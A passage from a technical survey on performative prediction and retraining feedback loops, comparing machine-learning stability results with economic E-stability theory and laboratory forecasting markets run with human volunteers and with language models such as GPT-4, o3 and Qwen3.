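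Reusing old batches helps for the same reason. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two batches raises the limit on their own measure of feedback from 1 to about 1.155. Their measure ignores the sign of the feedback, but in the straight-line case averaging helps only when the slope is negative.

When there are many parameters, the size of the response can also be a misleading guide to whether retraining converges. Suppose that raising the forecast for a song by one adds four plays of its cover version, while raising the forecast for the cover by one adds only 0.1 plays of the original. Then ε is 4, four times the theorem's limit for squared error. But an error in the song's forecast can return to it only through the cover's small effect on the original. An error of 1 in the song's forecast causes an error of 4 in the cover's forecast after one round, which causes an error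 of 0.4 in the song's forecast after two. After four rounds, the song's error is 0.16. Hardt proves that in a linear model, last-batch retraining converges from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of the feedback have absolute values below 1 + δ. Here they are 0.63 and −0.63, so the forecasts converge without a penalty.

The gradient result is narrower, because Hardt proves it only for feedback with the same slope in every direction. Some such restriction is necessary, since gradient learning can spiral away from an E-stable equilibrium. E-stability is therefore a reliable guide for a company that refits its model from scratch on pooled data, but less reliable for one that keeps making small updates to the same model.

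### What a penalty preserves and what it destroys

Smaller steps do nothing for positive feedback above 1, which is the case Hardt is most interested in. For a video whose stable signal is a, each round of last-batch retraining with the penalty gives

new θ = (a + bθ) / (1 + δ)

The penalty divides both a and b by 1 + δ, so a large enough δ brings any slope below 1. The forecast then converges to a/(1 + δ − b). In the economists' terms, the penalty changes the T-map, much as a sales tax does in the cobweb market, but it works by shrinking the forecast people respond to rather than by weakening firms' response.

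If b is the same for every video, the final forecasts are all the same multiple of the videos' stable signals, and they rank the videos correctly. This is the stable-signal theorem, which holds for any positive b and any nonzero stable signal. It also holds if the platform shows some videos far more often than others, as long as every video appears sometimes, because the best forecast for a video depends only on that video's own average. Hardt describes the stabilising effect of retraining as "directional, not absolute", meaning that the forecasts preserve the ranking of the stable signals but not their values.

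The forecasts can be far too low. Suppose a = 1, b = 3 and δ = 6, which is twice b, as Hardt suggests. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 0.143, 0.204, 0.230 and settle at 0.25. Viewers then watch for 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 minutes, seven times the forecast. The company could multiply the forecast by seven to estimate its advertising revenue, as long as the system that ranks the videos didn't use the corrected number, because viewers who responded to a forecast of 1.75 would watch for 6.25 minutes.

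A penalty of 6 has the same effect on the fit as adding, for each real viewer, six imaginary ones who watched for zero minutes, which is why the forecasts are too low. A better remedy may be to use data from outside the loop. In Lee and Zrnic's framework, drawing six sevenths of the data from outside lowers a slope of 3 to 3/7, as the penalty does, but pulls the forecasts towards the average in the outside data instead of towards zero. That average would be a real watch time if the outside data came from viewers who saw the videos in random order, but six viewers in seven would then see a random page.

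Hardt also shows that multiplying the penalised forecast by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b) recovers the self-confirming one. With b = 3 and δ = 6 the multiplier is −2, so 0.25 becomes −0.5. This forecast is self-confirming, since 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5, but watch time can't be negative. A video with twice the stable signal has a self-confirming forecast of −1, so a platform that ranked videos by these forecasts would put the worst ones first. When b is above 1, the penalised forecast is a better guide than the self-confirming one.

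Everything so far assumes that all videos have the same slope. Suppose one video has a quality of 1.0 and a slope of 0.2, and another has a quality of 0.9 and a slope of 0.5. Without a penalty, their forecasts settle at 1.25 and 1.8, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt allows for unequal slopes and notes that the stable forecasts then may not align with the stable signal, but the paper's conclusion that the ranking survives omits this qualification.

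A heavier penalty can restore the correct order. With δ = 1, which is twice the larger slope, the forecasts are 0.56 and 0.60, still in the wrong order. With δ = 3 they are 0.263 and 0.257, so the better video has the higher forecast. The order switches at δ = 2.2. As the penalty grows, the forecasts shrink and influence viewers less, so the data come to reflect mostly quality. But a company that does not know the slopes cannot tell when the penalty is large enough, because the forecasts converge smoothly at every value of δ above zero.

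### Normalised retraining

A ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the forecasts, so a platform can rescale them after every round. In Hardt's second method, the company treats its forecasts for all videos as one long arrow, stretches or shrinks the arrow to length 1, and deploys the result. Viewers respond to the rescaled forecasts, and the company retrains and rescales again. If the true qualities also form an arrow of length 1, the only remaining error is the angle between the two arrows. For any b of zero or more, each round multiplies the tangent of half that angle by at most

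b / (a + b)

The one exception is a platform that starts with forecasts pointing exactly the wrong way.

In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 percent on the platform's ranking and 10 percent on the item's quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the error bound shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. If the platform retrains every month, that is almost two years. Errors in the ranking may disappear sooner. If two videos have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6 and the platform starts with the forecasts reversed, at 0.6 and 0.8, the first round moves the forecasts to about 0.62 and 0.78. The better video ranks first after the seventh round.

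Ordinary last-batch retraining also converges here, because the slope of 0.9 is below 1. It does so at the same rate and settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the quality. The 2020 theorem already covers this case. Normalisation is needed only for slopes of 1 or more. For example, with a = 1 and b = 3, ordinary retraining diverges, but the bound for normalised retraining falls by a quarter each round.

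In this example, the training schedule matters more than the choice between the two methods. The table shows how many rounds it takes to shrink the gap between the current and final forecasts by 90% for a video with a = 1.

| Method | b = 0.9 | b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last batch | 22 | Never |
| Gain of 0.5 | 45 | 2 |
| Pooled | About 5 billion | 3 |
| Last batch, penalty of 2 | 2, but settles at 0.48 instead of 10 | 4, but settles at 0.22 instead of 0.4 |

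Pooling all past data is the safest schedule under negative feedback and nearly useless under strong positive feedback, although E-stability holds in both columns.

Normalisation can also fail under negative feedback, which the theorem excludes. With a = 1 and b = −3, a platform that starts with perfect forecasts gets data equal to −2 times the qualities, so its new forecasts, after rescaling, rank the videos in reverse order. The next round gives 4 times the qualities, which restores the correct order, and the platform keeps alternating between the two rankings. Normalisation does not fix unequal slopes either. In the example with qualities of 1.0 and 0.9, viewers respond to the rescaled forecasts, which settle at about 0.66 and 0.75, in the wrong order.

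### Estimating the slope from past retrainings

A company has to know b to choose among these remedies. Without a penalty, the ratio of two successive changes in the forecast reveals it, as in the running example. With a penalty, Hardt multiplies that ratio by 1 + δ. The company can then stop retraining and go straight to the self-confirming forecast:

stable forecast = θ + (T(θ) − θ) / (1 − b)

This is the correction that Marcet and Sargent say their least-squares forecasters leave out, and it works even where retraining diverges.

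Dividing by 1 − b is risky when b is close to 1. If the true slope is 0.95, a company that starts from a forecast of 0 and estimates the slope at 0.9 will jump to 10 instead of 20.

Small changes in the world can produce errors larger than that. In the running example, with a = 1 and b = 0.6, the forecasts go from 1 to 1.6 to 1.96. If viewers' underlying interest in the video rises by 10 percent before the second retraining, a becomes 1.1 and the third forecast is 2.06 instead. The formula then gives a slope of 0.77 and a stable forecast of 3.57, but the correct stable forecast has only risen from 2.5 to 2.75. A platform cannot tell from three models alone whether viewers' interest or their response to the forecasts has changed.

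The best time to measure the slope is early, while the forecasts are still moving. If sampling error shifts each retrained forecast by about 0.05, the first three models in the running example are enough to estimate b to within roughly 0.12. By the tenth retraining, the forecast moves by only 0.006, so the estimate mostly reflects sampling error. A company whose model has already settled would have to deliberately change its forecasts to learn how people respond.

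When videos have different slopes, the company can compute a ratio for each video separately. A single overall ratio is a weighted average of the slopes, and it changes over time. For the two videos with slopes of 0.2 and 0.5, starting from forecasts of 0, the overall ratio is 0.33 after two retrainings, then 0.45, and it approaches 0.5. It approaches the largest slope because the changes in the other forecasts die out sooner. This makes the overall ratio useful to a company worried about divergence, since the largest slope would cause it.

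If forecasts for different videos affect one another, the company needs the full matrix of slopes. In principle, Hardt's method can recover it if the model changes in enough different directions, but a model with 100 parameters requires 102 successive versions. At one retraining a month, collecting the data would take eight and a half years, and everything else would have to stay the same during that time.

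The company must also wait for people to finish responding. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) separates the stability of market prices under fixed AI forecasters from the stability of retraining, because with some nonlinear forecasting rules the distribution of prices keeps adjusting before any model is retrained. A trading firm that retrained too early would see only part of the response and underestimate a positive slope.

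### The three differences from economics

The first of the three differences Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list is that a machine-learning model may be too simple to fit the truth. They attribute the gap between stable and optimal models to this limitation.

Economists had already studied limited models. If error is measured as squared error, a performatively stable model of limited form is a restricted-perceptions equilibrium, like the one the farmers who ignored rainfall reached.

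The gap between stable and optimal models seems to have a different cause. The farmers settled on a coefficient of 3.75, which is also optimal because the part of the price they cannot predict has the same variance whatever they forecast. In the example of the patients who recovered more often after hopeful forecasts, the model could represent the true probabilities exactly, but the stable model was still not optimal because the forecast changed how unpredictable the outcome was. A limited model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the gap.

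Newer economic work goes beyond restricted perceptions in a way that suits machine learning. The farmers' list of variables was fixed in advance, whereas a company usually uses data to choose how detailed its model should be. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026) models this choice in a game where each player builds a predictive model from a noisy training sample drawn from the equilibrium itself. Because the samples are random, the models and the players' behaviour are random too. As the noise vanishes, players end up with the most detailed model available. With noise, one of the paper's games has asymmetric equilibria that its Nash equilibrium rules out.

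Economists also study how much a wrong model harms the people who rely on it, a question that performative prediction leaves open. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* proposes that beliefs about prices should come close to actual prices in familiar conditions, with the size of a mistake measured by the resulting loss of welfare. Performative optimality instead requires the lowest prediction error, and the difference matters for the older patients in the recovery example.

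The second difference is that people can change the inputs to a model as well as the outcome. Marcet and Sargent's investment example already has this feature, since firms forecast capital from past capital, which depends on earlier forecasts. Their theorem shows that such changes do not affect stability close to the equilibrium, and Hardt also finds that changes in the mix of inputs do not affect last-batch retraining. Both results assume that the model can fit the average outcome for every input. In QuantEcon's version of this requirement, the regression must include every variable that affects the actual outcome.

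When a variable is missing, changes in the inputs can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a bank predicts losses from applicants' debts and ignores their savings. Let T(θ) = 1.5 + 0.6θ, where 0.5 of the intercept comes from the association between debts and savings. Suppose a higher coefficient on debt also changes who applies, which strengthens that association by 0.5 for each unit of the coefficient. The T-map becomes 1.5 + 1.1θ, and learning diverges, although the direct effect of the forecast on losses is still only 0.6. Missing variables and changing inputs matter much more together than apart, and the economists' standard examples do not combine them.

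The third difference is that a deployed model makes a separate prediction about each person or item. If each outcome responds only to its own prediction, each can be analysed separately as a straight line with its own a and b. The analysis is harder when the items compete. Suppose two videos share one audience, so that raising the forecast for either by 1 minute adds 0.6 minutes to its own watch time and takes 0.6 minutes from the other's. Raising both forecasts by the same amount changes neither watch time. But if one forecast rises by 1 minute and the other falls by 1, the first video gains 1.2 minutes and the second loses 1.2. The eigenvalue for this difference is 1.2, which is above 1, so the equilibrium is not E-stable, and retraining moves the gap between the two forecasts further from its equilibrium value.

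An economist who studied only total watch time would find no feedback in this system. The third difference requires no new mathematics, since Marcet and Sargent's theorem covers any finite number of forecasts, but it does change where to look for instability. Instability in national economies usually comes from everyone's forecasts rising together, while on a platform with a fixed audience it comes from differences between the forecasts for individual items.

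### Where straight lines mislead

Some responses that look nonlinear are linear on a different scale. Hardt shows that if the log-odds of a click are a straight-line function of the model's log-odds forecast, retraining with the usual loss for probabilities follows the same line. If the line has intercept a = 1 and slope b = 0.5, the forecast settles at log-odds of 2, or 88 percent, compared with 73 percent if the forecast had no influence. The result extends to other smooth, one-to-one response curves, but only if the company builds its loss function from the curve, which requires knowing the curve first.

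Rankings do not respond this smoothly. Suppose the top slot on a page adds half a minute to the watch time of the video in it. One video has a quality of 1.0 minutes and the other 0.9, and the worse one starts on top. It is watched for 1.4 minutes and the better one for 1.0, so the retrained model keeps them in that order. A penalty or normalisation that shrinks both forecasts equally does not change the order. Small changes to the forecasts do not change it either, so the local feedback slope is zero and the wrong ranking easily passes the test for E-stability. The platform would discover its mistake only by swapping the two videos, after which it would see 1.5 and 0.9 minutes and keep the right order.

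Video quality is a stable signal in this example, but retraining never recovers it. The example does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that watch time varies in proportion to the forecast. But Hardt offers ranking as the main use of normalisation, and real pages have a limited number of slots. The theorem's guarantee is more convincing for systems in which a slightly higher forecast brings slightly more exposure, such as one that picks videos at random with probabilities based on their forecasts.

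Cut-offs cause the same kind of jump in medicine and education. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". Kinks, where the response changes slope but does not jump, are milder. Central banks cannot push interest rates far below zero, so the economy's response to expectations has a kink at that point, and a model can have several equilibria. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) finds that only one of the rational expectations equilibria in such a model is E-stable. The local test still works there because each equilibrium lies on a smooth stretch of the response.

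The T-map takes a deployed model to the best fit to its data, but training a large neural network rarely finds a unique best fit. Two runs on the same data can produce different weights and somewhat different predictions, so the map gives a range of models instead of one. Whether retraining converges may therefore depend on whether the company starts each run from the previous network or from scratch, a choice that has no counterpart in least squares.

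Methods for convex problems may also fail for neural networks. Farina and Perdomo prove that when feedback is weak, averaging the parameters of a suitable stable mixture of models gives a single stable model. Their proof works up to the limit εβ/γ = 1, where earlier methods slow to a halt. But it requires a loss that curves upwards in every parameter, and the usual losses for neural networks do not. Averaging the weights of two networks can also give a third that predicts worse than either. Their method for finding the mixture needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They note that a large platform may deploy only a few dozen models a year, which is far too few for a network with a billion parameters.

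The clearest evidence that neural networks can fail when an equilibrium exists comes from economists who use them to solve economic models. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) is about solving models of economies that suffer rare disasters. The standard method simulates the economy using the network's current decision rule and trains the network to satisfy the model's equations in the situations that the simulation produces. The network therefore influences its own training data, and it can fit those data closely while being wrong about disasters, which almost never occur in the simulation.

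In a model of several countries, the standard method reached a verified solution from none of its random starting points. Schaab and Scheidegger added rare and stressed situations to the training data, used a second network to reduce the computation needed for expectations, and reached a solution from nearly all the starting points. In a simpler growth model, the wider training data cut the errors in disasters to about a tenth, and nearly all of that gain remained without the second network. Part of the difficulty was probably due to ordinary numerical problems rather than feedback, so the experiment does not measure a slope. But it shows that a fixed point and a flexible model are not enough to reach a solution if the model's own behaviour determines its training data.

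*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* predicts that this will usually happen with neural networks that cannot represent the truth. The learner "converges calmly to a wrong model", and more data of the same kind does not correct it. Schaab and Scheidegger could generate the missing situations because they had written down the equations of their economy. A company that wants to know how people would respond to a very different model has no such equations, so it must either deploy that model or find data from a setting it did not control.

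## Laboratory markets with human forecasters

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the feedback slope by choosing the rule that turns the volunteers' average forecast into the actual price. The volunteers earn more when their errors are smaller. They see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the rule or each other's forecasts. Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder introduced these "learning-to-forecast" experiments in 1993.

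### Two markets that differ only in sign

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) directly compared positive and negative feedback in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*. In February 2003 they put 78 people, mostly students at the University of Amsterdam, into 13 markets of six forecasters each. Every market ran for 50 periods.

In six of the markets the participants advised producers like those in Muth's market:

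price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

In the other seven they advised investors, who buy more when they expect a high price and so drive it up:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise

The feedback slope b is therefore −20/21 in the first kind of market and 20/21 in the second. The self-confirming forecast is 60 in both, and the noise has a standard deviation of one half.

According to the first write-up of the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), prices in the negative-feedback markets fluctuated widely for a few periods and then settled close to 60, in most cases well before period 10. In the positive-feedback markets, the six forecasters usually agreed with one another after a single period, but on a price other than 60. Most of these prices swung slowly around 60 in waves that seemed to be getting smaller, and in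 two markets the price stayed above 60 with no clear sign of falling. When one participant made a wild forecast, the negative-feedback markets absorbed it, but in some positive-feedback markets it set off a larger swing.

In the 2006 version of the paper, the typical distance from 60 was significantly smaller in the negative-feedback markets than in the positive-feedback markets in 44 of 48 periods.

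Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. If all six people in a positive-feedback market forecast 70, the price averages 69.5, so each misses by about the size of an ordinary random shock. In a negative-feedback market the same forecasts produce a price of 50.5, and everybody misses by almost 20. A positive-feedback market therefore gives people little reason to move towards 60 and rewards them for forecasting what the others forecast. Negative feedback rewards disagreeing with the majority, because when most people forecast too high, the price comes in low, and whoever expected that does best.

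### Slow learning and trend-following

Both equilibria are E-stable, but the speed of learning depends on 1 − b, which is 41/21 under negative feedback and only 1/21 under positive feedback. The table shows how much of an initial gap from 60 would remain if everyone used the same simple rule and there were no noise.

| Forecasting rule | b = −20/21, after 10 periods | b = 20/21, after 10 periods | b = 20/21, after 50 periods |
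|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last price | 61%, on alternating sides | 61% | 9% |
| Move halfway to the last price | Under 1% | 79% | 30% |
| Average all past prices | Under 1% | 87% | 81% |

People who repeated the last price would close the gap equally slowly in both markets. The quick convergence under negative feedback suggests that people there did something closer to averaging past prices, which cancels out the alternating errors. Under positive feedback, averaging is even slower than repeating the last price, and cutting the gap to a tenth would take about 10^21 times as much data.

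Slow learning can explain why the positive-feedback markets had not settled after 50 periods, but not why prices moved in waves. Under every rule in the table, a price that starts below 60 in a positive-feedback market rises slowly and, apart from noise, never crosses 60.

Trend-following does produce waves. Suppose everybody forecasts

last price + g × (last price − the price before it)

where g is the share of the latest change that people expect to see again. If the first two prices are 50 and 52 and g is 0.95, the price in the positive-feedback market passes 60 in period 6 and reaches almost 67 in period 12 before it turns down. People who repeated the last price would have brought it to only about 55 by then.

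Heemeijer and colleagues estimated each participant's forecasting rule and found that a simple formula adequately described 40 of the 78. The formula combines the equilibrium price, the last price, the person's own last forecast and the latest price change. Of these 40 people, the 21 in positive-feedback markets tended to extrapolate price changes and give the equilibrium price no weight. Most of the 19 in negative-feedback markets had a trend coefficient near zero, and their forecasts were roughly an average of the last price and the equilibrium price of 60.

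The T-map offers a reason for the difference. If everybody in one of these markets extrapolates with a coefficient of g, prices follow a trend with a coefficient of b × g. Under positive feedback, people who use 0.9 produce data in which the best-fitting coefficient is 0.86, so the trend is almost as strong as they assumed. Under negative feedback the best fit is −0.86, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. If everybody forecasts the last price plus even 3 percent of the latest change, a negative-feedback market swings ever more widely. People may well bring the same habit of following trends to both kinds of market and lose it only under negative feedback, where it fails so visibly.

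The trend rule is thus subject to the same slow correction as the price level. It is self-confirming only when g is zero, so people who estimated g by least squares would eventually abandon it. With a slope of 20/21, that would take longer than any laboratory session.

### Bubbles

Hommes, Sonnemans, Tuinstra and van de Velden (2008) observed much larger swings in an experiment that Bao, Hennequin and colleagues describe in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (2019). In each market, six people forecast the price of a stock whose fundamental value, its average dividend divided by the interest rate, was 60. Participants knew the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated this value. In five of the six markets, the price rose far above 60, reaching up to fifteen times that value. It stopped rising only when forecasts hit a limit of 1,000,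 and then it crashed.

With an interest rate of 5 percent, b is 1/1.05, which is again 20/21. But here today's price depends on what people expect for tomorrow, and they must forecast tomorrow's price before they see today's. This timing allows self-confirming paths other than a constant 60. If everyone expects the gap above 60 to grow by 5 percent every period, it does, and nobody makes an error. On these paths the price grows without limit, and economists usually rule them out by assumption. The participants did not follow them exactly, but a forecaster who extrapolates a steady rise in such a market is not obviously making a mistake.

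Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 to 32 people per market. Large bubbles formed in six of seven markets, faster than in the small groups. Individual errors did not cancel out in the larger groups because everyone saw the same price history and extrapolated it, so they made the same errors.

Bubbles also form when people, rather than software, do the trading. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2015), in *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and -optimise Experiments*, used a slope of 20/21 and a fundamental value of 66, and had people forecast, trade, or do both. Prices strayed further from the fundamental value when people traded than when they only forecast, and the highest peak was more than three times that value. Of the 18 markets in the paper's 2014 draft, only one came within 5 of the fundamental value and stayed there.

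### How close to 1 is too close

A slope of 20/21 is 5 percent below the limit for E-stability. Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, looked for the point at which people's forecasts become unstable. Their 234 participants, in groups of six, forecast the prices of two goods that influenced each other, so the feedback had two eigenvalues instead of one slope. The equilibrium price of each good was 13, and there was no noise.

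When the larger eigenvalue was 0.7, prices from period 11 onwards were on average 5 percent away from 13. When it was 0.95, they were 219 percent away, although the equilibrium is E-stable in both cases. At 1.1, where theory predicts instability, prices rose to the upper limit of 100 in some groups, fell to zero in some, and kept oscillating in others.

Hennequin and colleagues also tried complex eigenvalues, which make forecasts spiral. In one treatment the eigenvalues had an absolute value of 0.95 but a real part of only 0.67, and prices averaged 14 percent from equilibrium. Forecasters who repeated the last price would converge about equally slowly whether the 0.95 was real or complex, but the people in the experiment did far better with the complex pair. The E-stability condition, which depends only on real parts, seems to be based on the right quantity but to set the limit too high.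 In simulations with a model of rule-switching forecasters, fitted to the experimental data, markets were unstable when the real part was between about 0.85 and 1 and the imaginary part was small. The experiment did not test any value between 0.7 and 0.95, so the 0.85 is an estimate from the model.

Hennequin and colleagues summarise results from a laboratory version of the New Keynesian economy, which show the same pattern. When the central bank raised its interest rate only slightly more than one-for-one with inflation, inflation could spiral even though the policy satisfied the Taylor principle. When the bank raised the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, the economy was stable. This fits Christiano and colleagues' calculations of learning speed.

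### Longer horizons and longer sessions

In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues changed the slope by changing how far ahead participants forecast. Participants owned and traded chickens that laid eggs. The researchers used chickens and eggs instead of the standard model's trees and fruit so that economics students would not recognise the model. Each participant forecast the average price of a chicken over the next T periods, and software worked out how many chickens the participant should buy or sell.

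In this model b is always between 0 and 1. It is largest when T is 1, where it equals the weight people give to the next period relative to the present one. It falls as T rises because a forecast of the distant future has less effect on what people want to buy today. If participants had had rational expectations, the horizon would have made no difference.

The forecast horizon made a large difference. Markets in which everyone looked one period ahead often strayed from the fundamental value for long stretches, while prices in markets with a ten-period horizon were consistent with convergence. The same was true of mixed markets with even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters. Evans and colleagues found that weaker feedback was only part of the reason. People forecasting ten periods ahead also disagreed more with one another, so they did not all follow the same trend.

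The benefit of long horizons may depend on the model. Evans and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work on a business-cycle model that is very stable when people learn with short horizons and less stable when they plan far ahead.

Most learning-to-forecast experiments stop after about 50 periods, which is too short to tell whether a market will never converge or just needs more time. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, ran 12 stock markets for 146 periods, with 25 seconds for each forecast. The slope was just under 20/21, since a few automated traders pulled the price towards its fundamental value. Up to period 50, prices in all 12 markets fluctuated as widely as in earlier experiments. Later the fluctuations shrank in 11 markets, and the price came closer to its fundamental value in 10. Some markets stabilised and then had another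 bubble, and in one the price stayed at nearly twice the fundamental value for about 60 periods.

The participants had come to follow trends less strongly. In the median market, they extrapolated 95 percent of the latest price change between periods 11 and 50, and 63 percent between periods 106 and 145. At the earlier rate, a swing lost half its height in about 14 periods, compared with about 3 at the later rate. Extrapolating more than 105 percent would have made the swings grow without end, so the early forecasts were close to that threshold.

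In another 19 markets, people had only six seconds per forecast. Until period 50, only two of these markets fluctuated more than the most stable market in which people had more time. Most of the hurried participants had no time to look for a trend, and one reported that they "almost always filled in the previous price". With practice they began to extrapolate too, and by the end their prices were about as volatile as those of the groups with more time.

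### Right prices from wrong rules

None of these experiments shows directly whether people learn by anything like least squares, because they record forecasts and not the rules behind them. Bao, Dai and Duffy (2024), in *Least Squares Learning?*, asked for the rule itself. The market is the one that Bray and Savin studied, with a weather index in place of the cost of fertiliser:

price = 9 − 0.5 × forecast + 0.9 × weather + noise

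Each of 93 participants was alone in a market for 50 periods. In each period, they saw the weather and used two sliders to set an intercept and a weight, and the software forecast the price as intercept + weight × weather. The self-confirming rule has an intercept of 6 and a weight of 0.6. The feedback slope is −0.5 for both the intercept and the weight, so the equilibrium is E-stable by a wide margin.

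The abstract reports that 97.8 percent of subjects achieved "weak convergence" to the equilibrium. The figure refers to 180 of 184 series of slider settings. A series passes the test if its settings tend to return to some average, even one far from equilibrium, so someone whose intercept hovered around 3 for the whole session could pass.

To pass a stricter test, participants had to bring both numbers to within 5 percent of their equilibrium values and keep them there. Whether they did depended on how much the weather varied.

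| Weather | Participants | Reached equilibrium and stayed | Behaved like least-squares learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies widely | 29 | 16 | 12 |
| Varies little, unrelated from one period to the next | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Varies little, persists from one period to the next | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 93 people, 25 reached the equilibrium and 12 adjusted their sliders roughly as a regression would have. A constant-gain rule described only 8 people, all in the group with widely varying weather, and gradient learning described even fewer.

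Yet prices were close to their equilibrium values almost everywhere. The average weather index was 10, and when the weather hardly changes, an intercept of 7 with a weight of 0.5 gives nearly the same forecasts as 6 with 0.6. Many participants seem to have found a combination that worked and stopped looking, which Bao and colleagues call satisficing, after Herbert Simon. This was only partly a human failing. In their simulations, least squares also failed to reach the equilibrium within 50 periods when the weather varied little, because the data contained too little information to tell the two rules apart.

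E-stability therefore predicted where prices would go in this market, even though most people did not learn the way the theorem assumes. The settled prices would have been a poor guide to what would happen if the weather suddenly became extreme. At a weather index of 20, the rule with an intercept of 7 forecasts 17, while the self-confirming rule forecasts 18.

### From people to trained models

These experiments establish cause and effect, which data from a national economy or a platform rarely can. Heemeijer and colleagues changed essentially only the direction of the feedback, so that change must explain why one set of markets settled and the other did not. The experiments also show that a market with human forecasters can meet the E-stability condition and still not settle within 50 periods, since markets with slopes around 0.95 met it and swung widely.

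However, the estimate that instability starts at a slope of 0.85 should not be applied to trained models. Anufriev and colleagues kept the slope the same but gave people less time, and the markets became more stable. The limit therefore depends on the forecasters' rule, and a model's rule depends on its inputs, training data and training schedule. A model that forecasts a single average cannot follow a trend, so under strong positive feedback it would approach equilibrium slowly, without oscillating.

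A model that receives recent prices as inputs can follow trends, and might learn this from data that trend-following people produced. Suppose it starts with a trend coefficient of 0.9 in the positive-feedback market of 2003, and the company retrains it on only the last batch, which is large enough to make noise negligible. Each retraining multiplies the coefficient by 20/21, so halving it takes about 14 rounds. People can change faster, dropping a rule as soon as they lose faith in it or picking it up again after seeing two rising prices.

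The designs also leave out much of what a deployed predictor does. Participants forecast one or two shared prices, not the watch times of many competing videos. The laboratory rule never changes, and its response is linear apart from limits on extreme prices. In most of these experiments, participants see one new price after each forecast, while a company may collect millions of observations between retrainings.

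The high earnings in the positive-feedback markets carry over to AI predictors, because they follow from the slope and not from human psychology. With a slope of 20/21, any forecaster's average error is only 1/21 of the forecast's distance from equilibrium. A company that judged its model by forecast error alone would see almost nothing wrong, even when the outcome was far from equilibrium. It is harder to infer from human behaviour whether a model would also produce the waves, and researchers have begun to test this by putting language models into the same markets.

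## Laboratory markets and model economies with AI forecasters

A language model can easily replace a volunteer in a learning-to-forecast experiment, because the volunteers only read instructions and a table of past prices and then type in a number. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) replaced the volunteers in the 2003 positive- and negative-feedback markets with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they queried in March and April 2024.

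### Two older models in the 2003 markets

The set-up was otherwise the same, with six copies of one model in each market and a self-confirming price of 60. In every period, each copy received the instructions, the direction of the feedback, all past prices and all of its own past forecasts. It had to write out its reasoning before giving its forecast.

Under negative feedback, people typically reach 60 within about ten periods. GPT-4 needed 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25, with swings that sometimes grew before they shrank. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the swings to naive forecasting, or repeating the last price. But strict repetition would have been slower still, leaving 30 percent of the initial gap after 25 periods. Moving each forecast 95 percent of the way from the previous one to the last price would leave 2 percent after 25 periods, and moving it 90 percent of the way would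 leave 4 percent after 12. The two models may therefore have used almost the same rule, with GPT-4 giving slightly more weight to its previous forecasts.

These convergence times come from runs in which each copy could reread its reasoning from the last three periods. When it could reread only the last period's reasoning, GPT-4 failed to converge in either kind of market. The prompt still contained the full list of prices and forecasts, so the failure seems to come from an inconsistent forecasting method rather than a lack of data.

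Under positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, as some human groups had, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and did not converge. Both models followed trends in these markets and mostly ignored them under negative feedback, as people do. GPT-4's trend coefficients were close to the human average of 0.67, and GPT-3.5's were higher. The copies differed from one another much less than people do.

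In one GPT-3.5 market, the price rose until period 39, when one copy forecast 2.5 less than it had the period before. The price then levelled off and fell until the session ended. In its written reasoning, that copy still predicted a further rise, so the lower number was probably a random draw. Such a small change could matter because the pull towards 60 gets stronger as the price rises. At a price of 100, for example, the six forecasters have to forecast 102 on average to keep the price there.

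### Fifteen models in a bubble-prone market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a laboratory stock market from 2008, in which most human groups had produced bubbles. Like the human participants, the models could work out the fundamental value of 60 but did not see the pricing rule, which sets today's price at 20/21 × (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3). Saxena and colleagues ran 15 models from five developers, with six copies of a model in each market and 6 to 20 markets per model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

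The table shows nine of the models and the human groups. A forecaster counts as biased if its forecasts were systematically too high or too low, or moved too much or too little with the price.

| Forecasters | Markets | With a bubble | Average peak price | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 75% |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 83% |
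| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 22% |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 40% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 0% |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Seven others, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, did not, but at least 79 percent of their forecasters were biased. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. They calculated this equilibrium before there were any prices to learn from, so their success is weak evidence about whether a learner would reach it.

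Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, came closest to the human results, but its bubbles peaked earlier than the human ones (after 7 periods, compared with 16) and took longer to lose half their height (9 periods, compared with 3).

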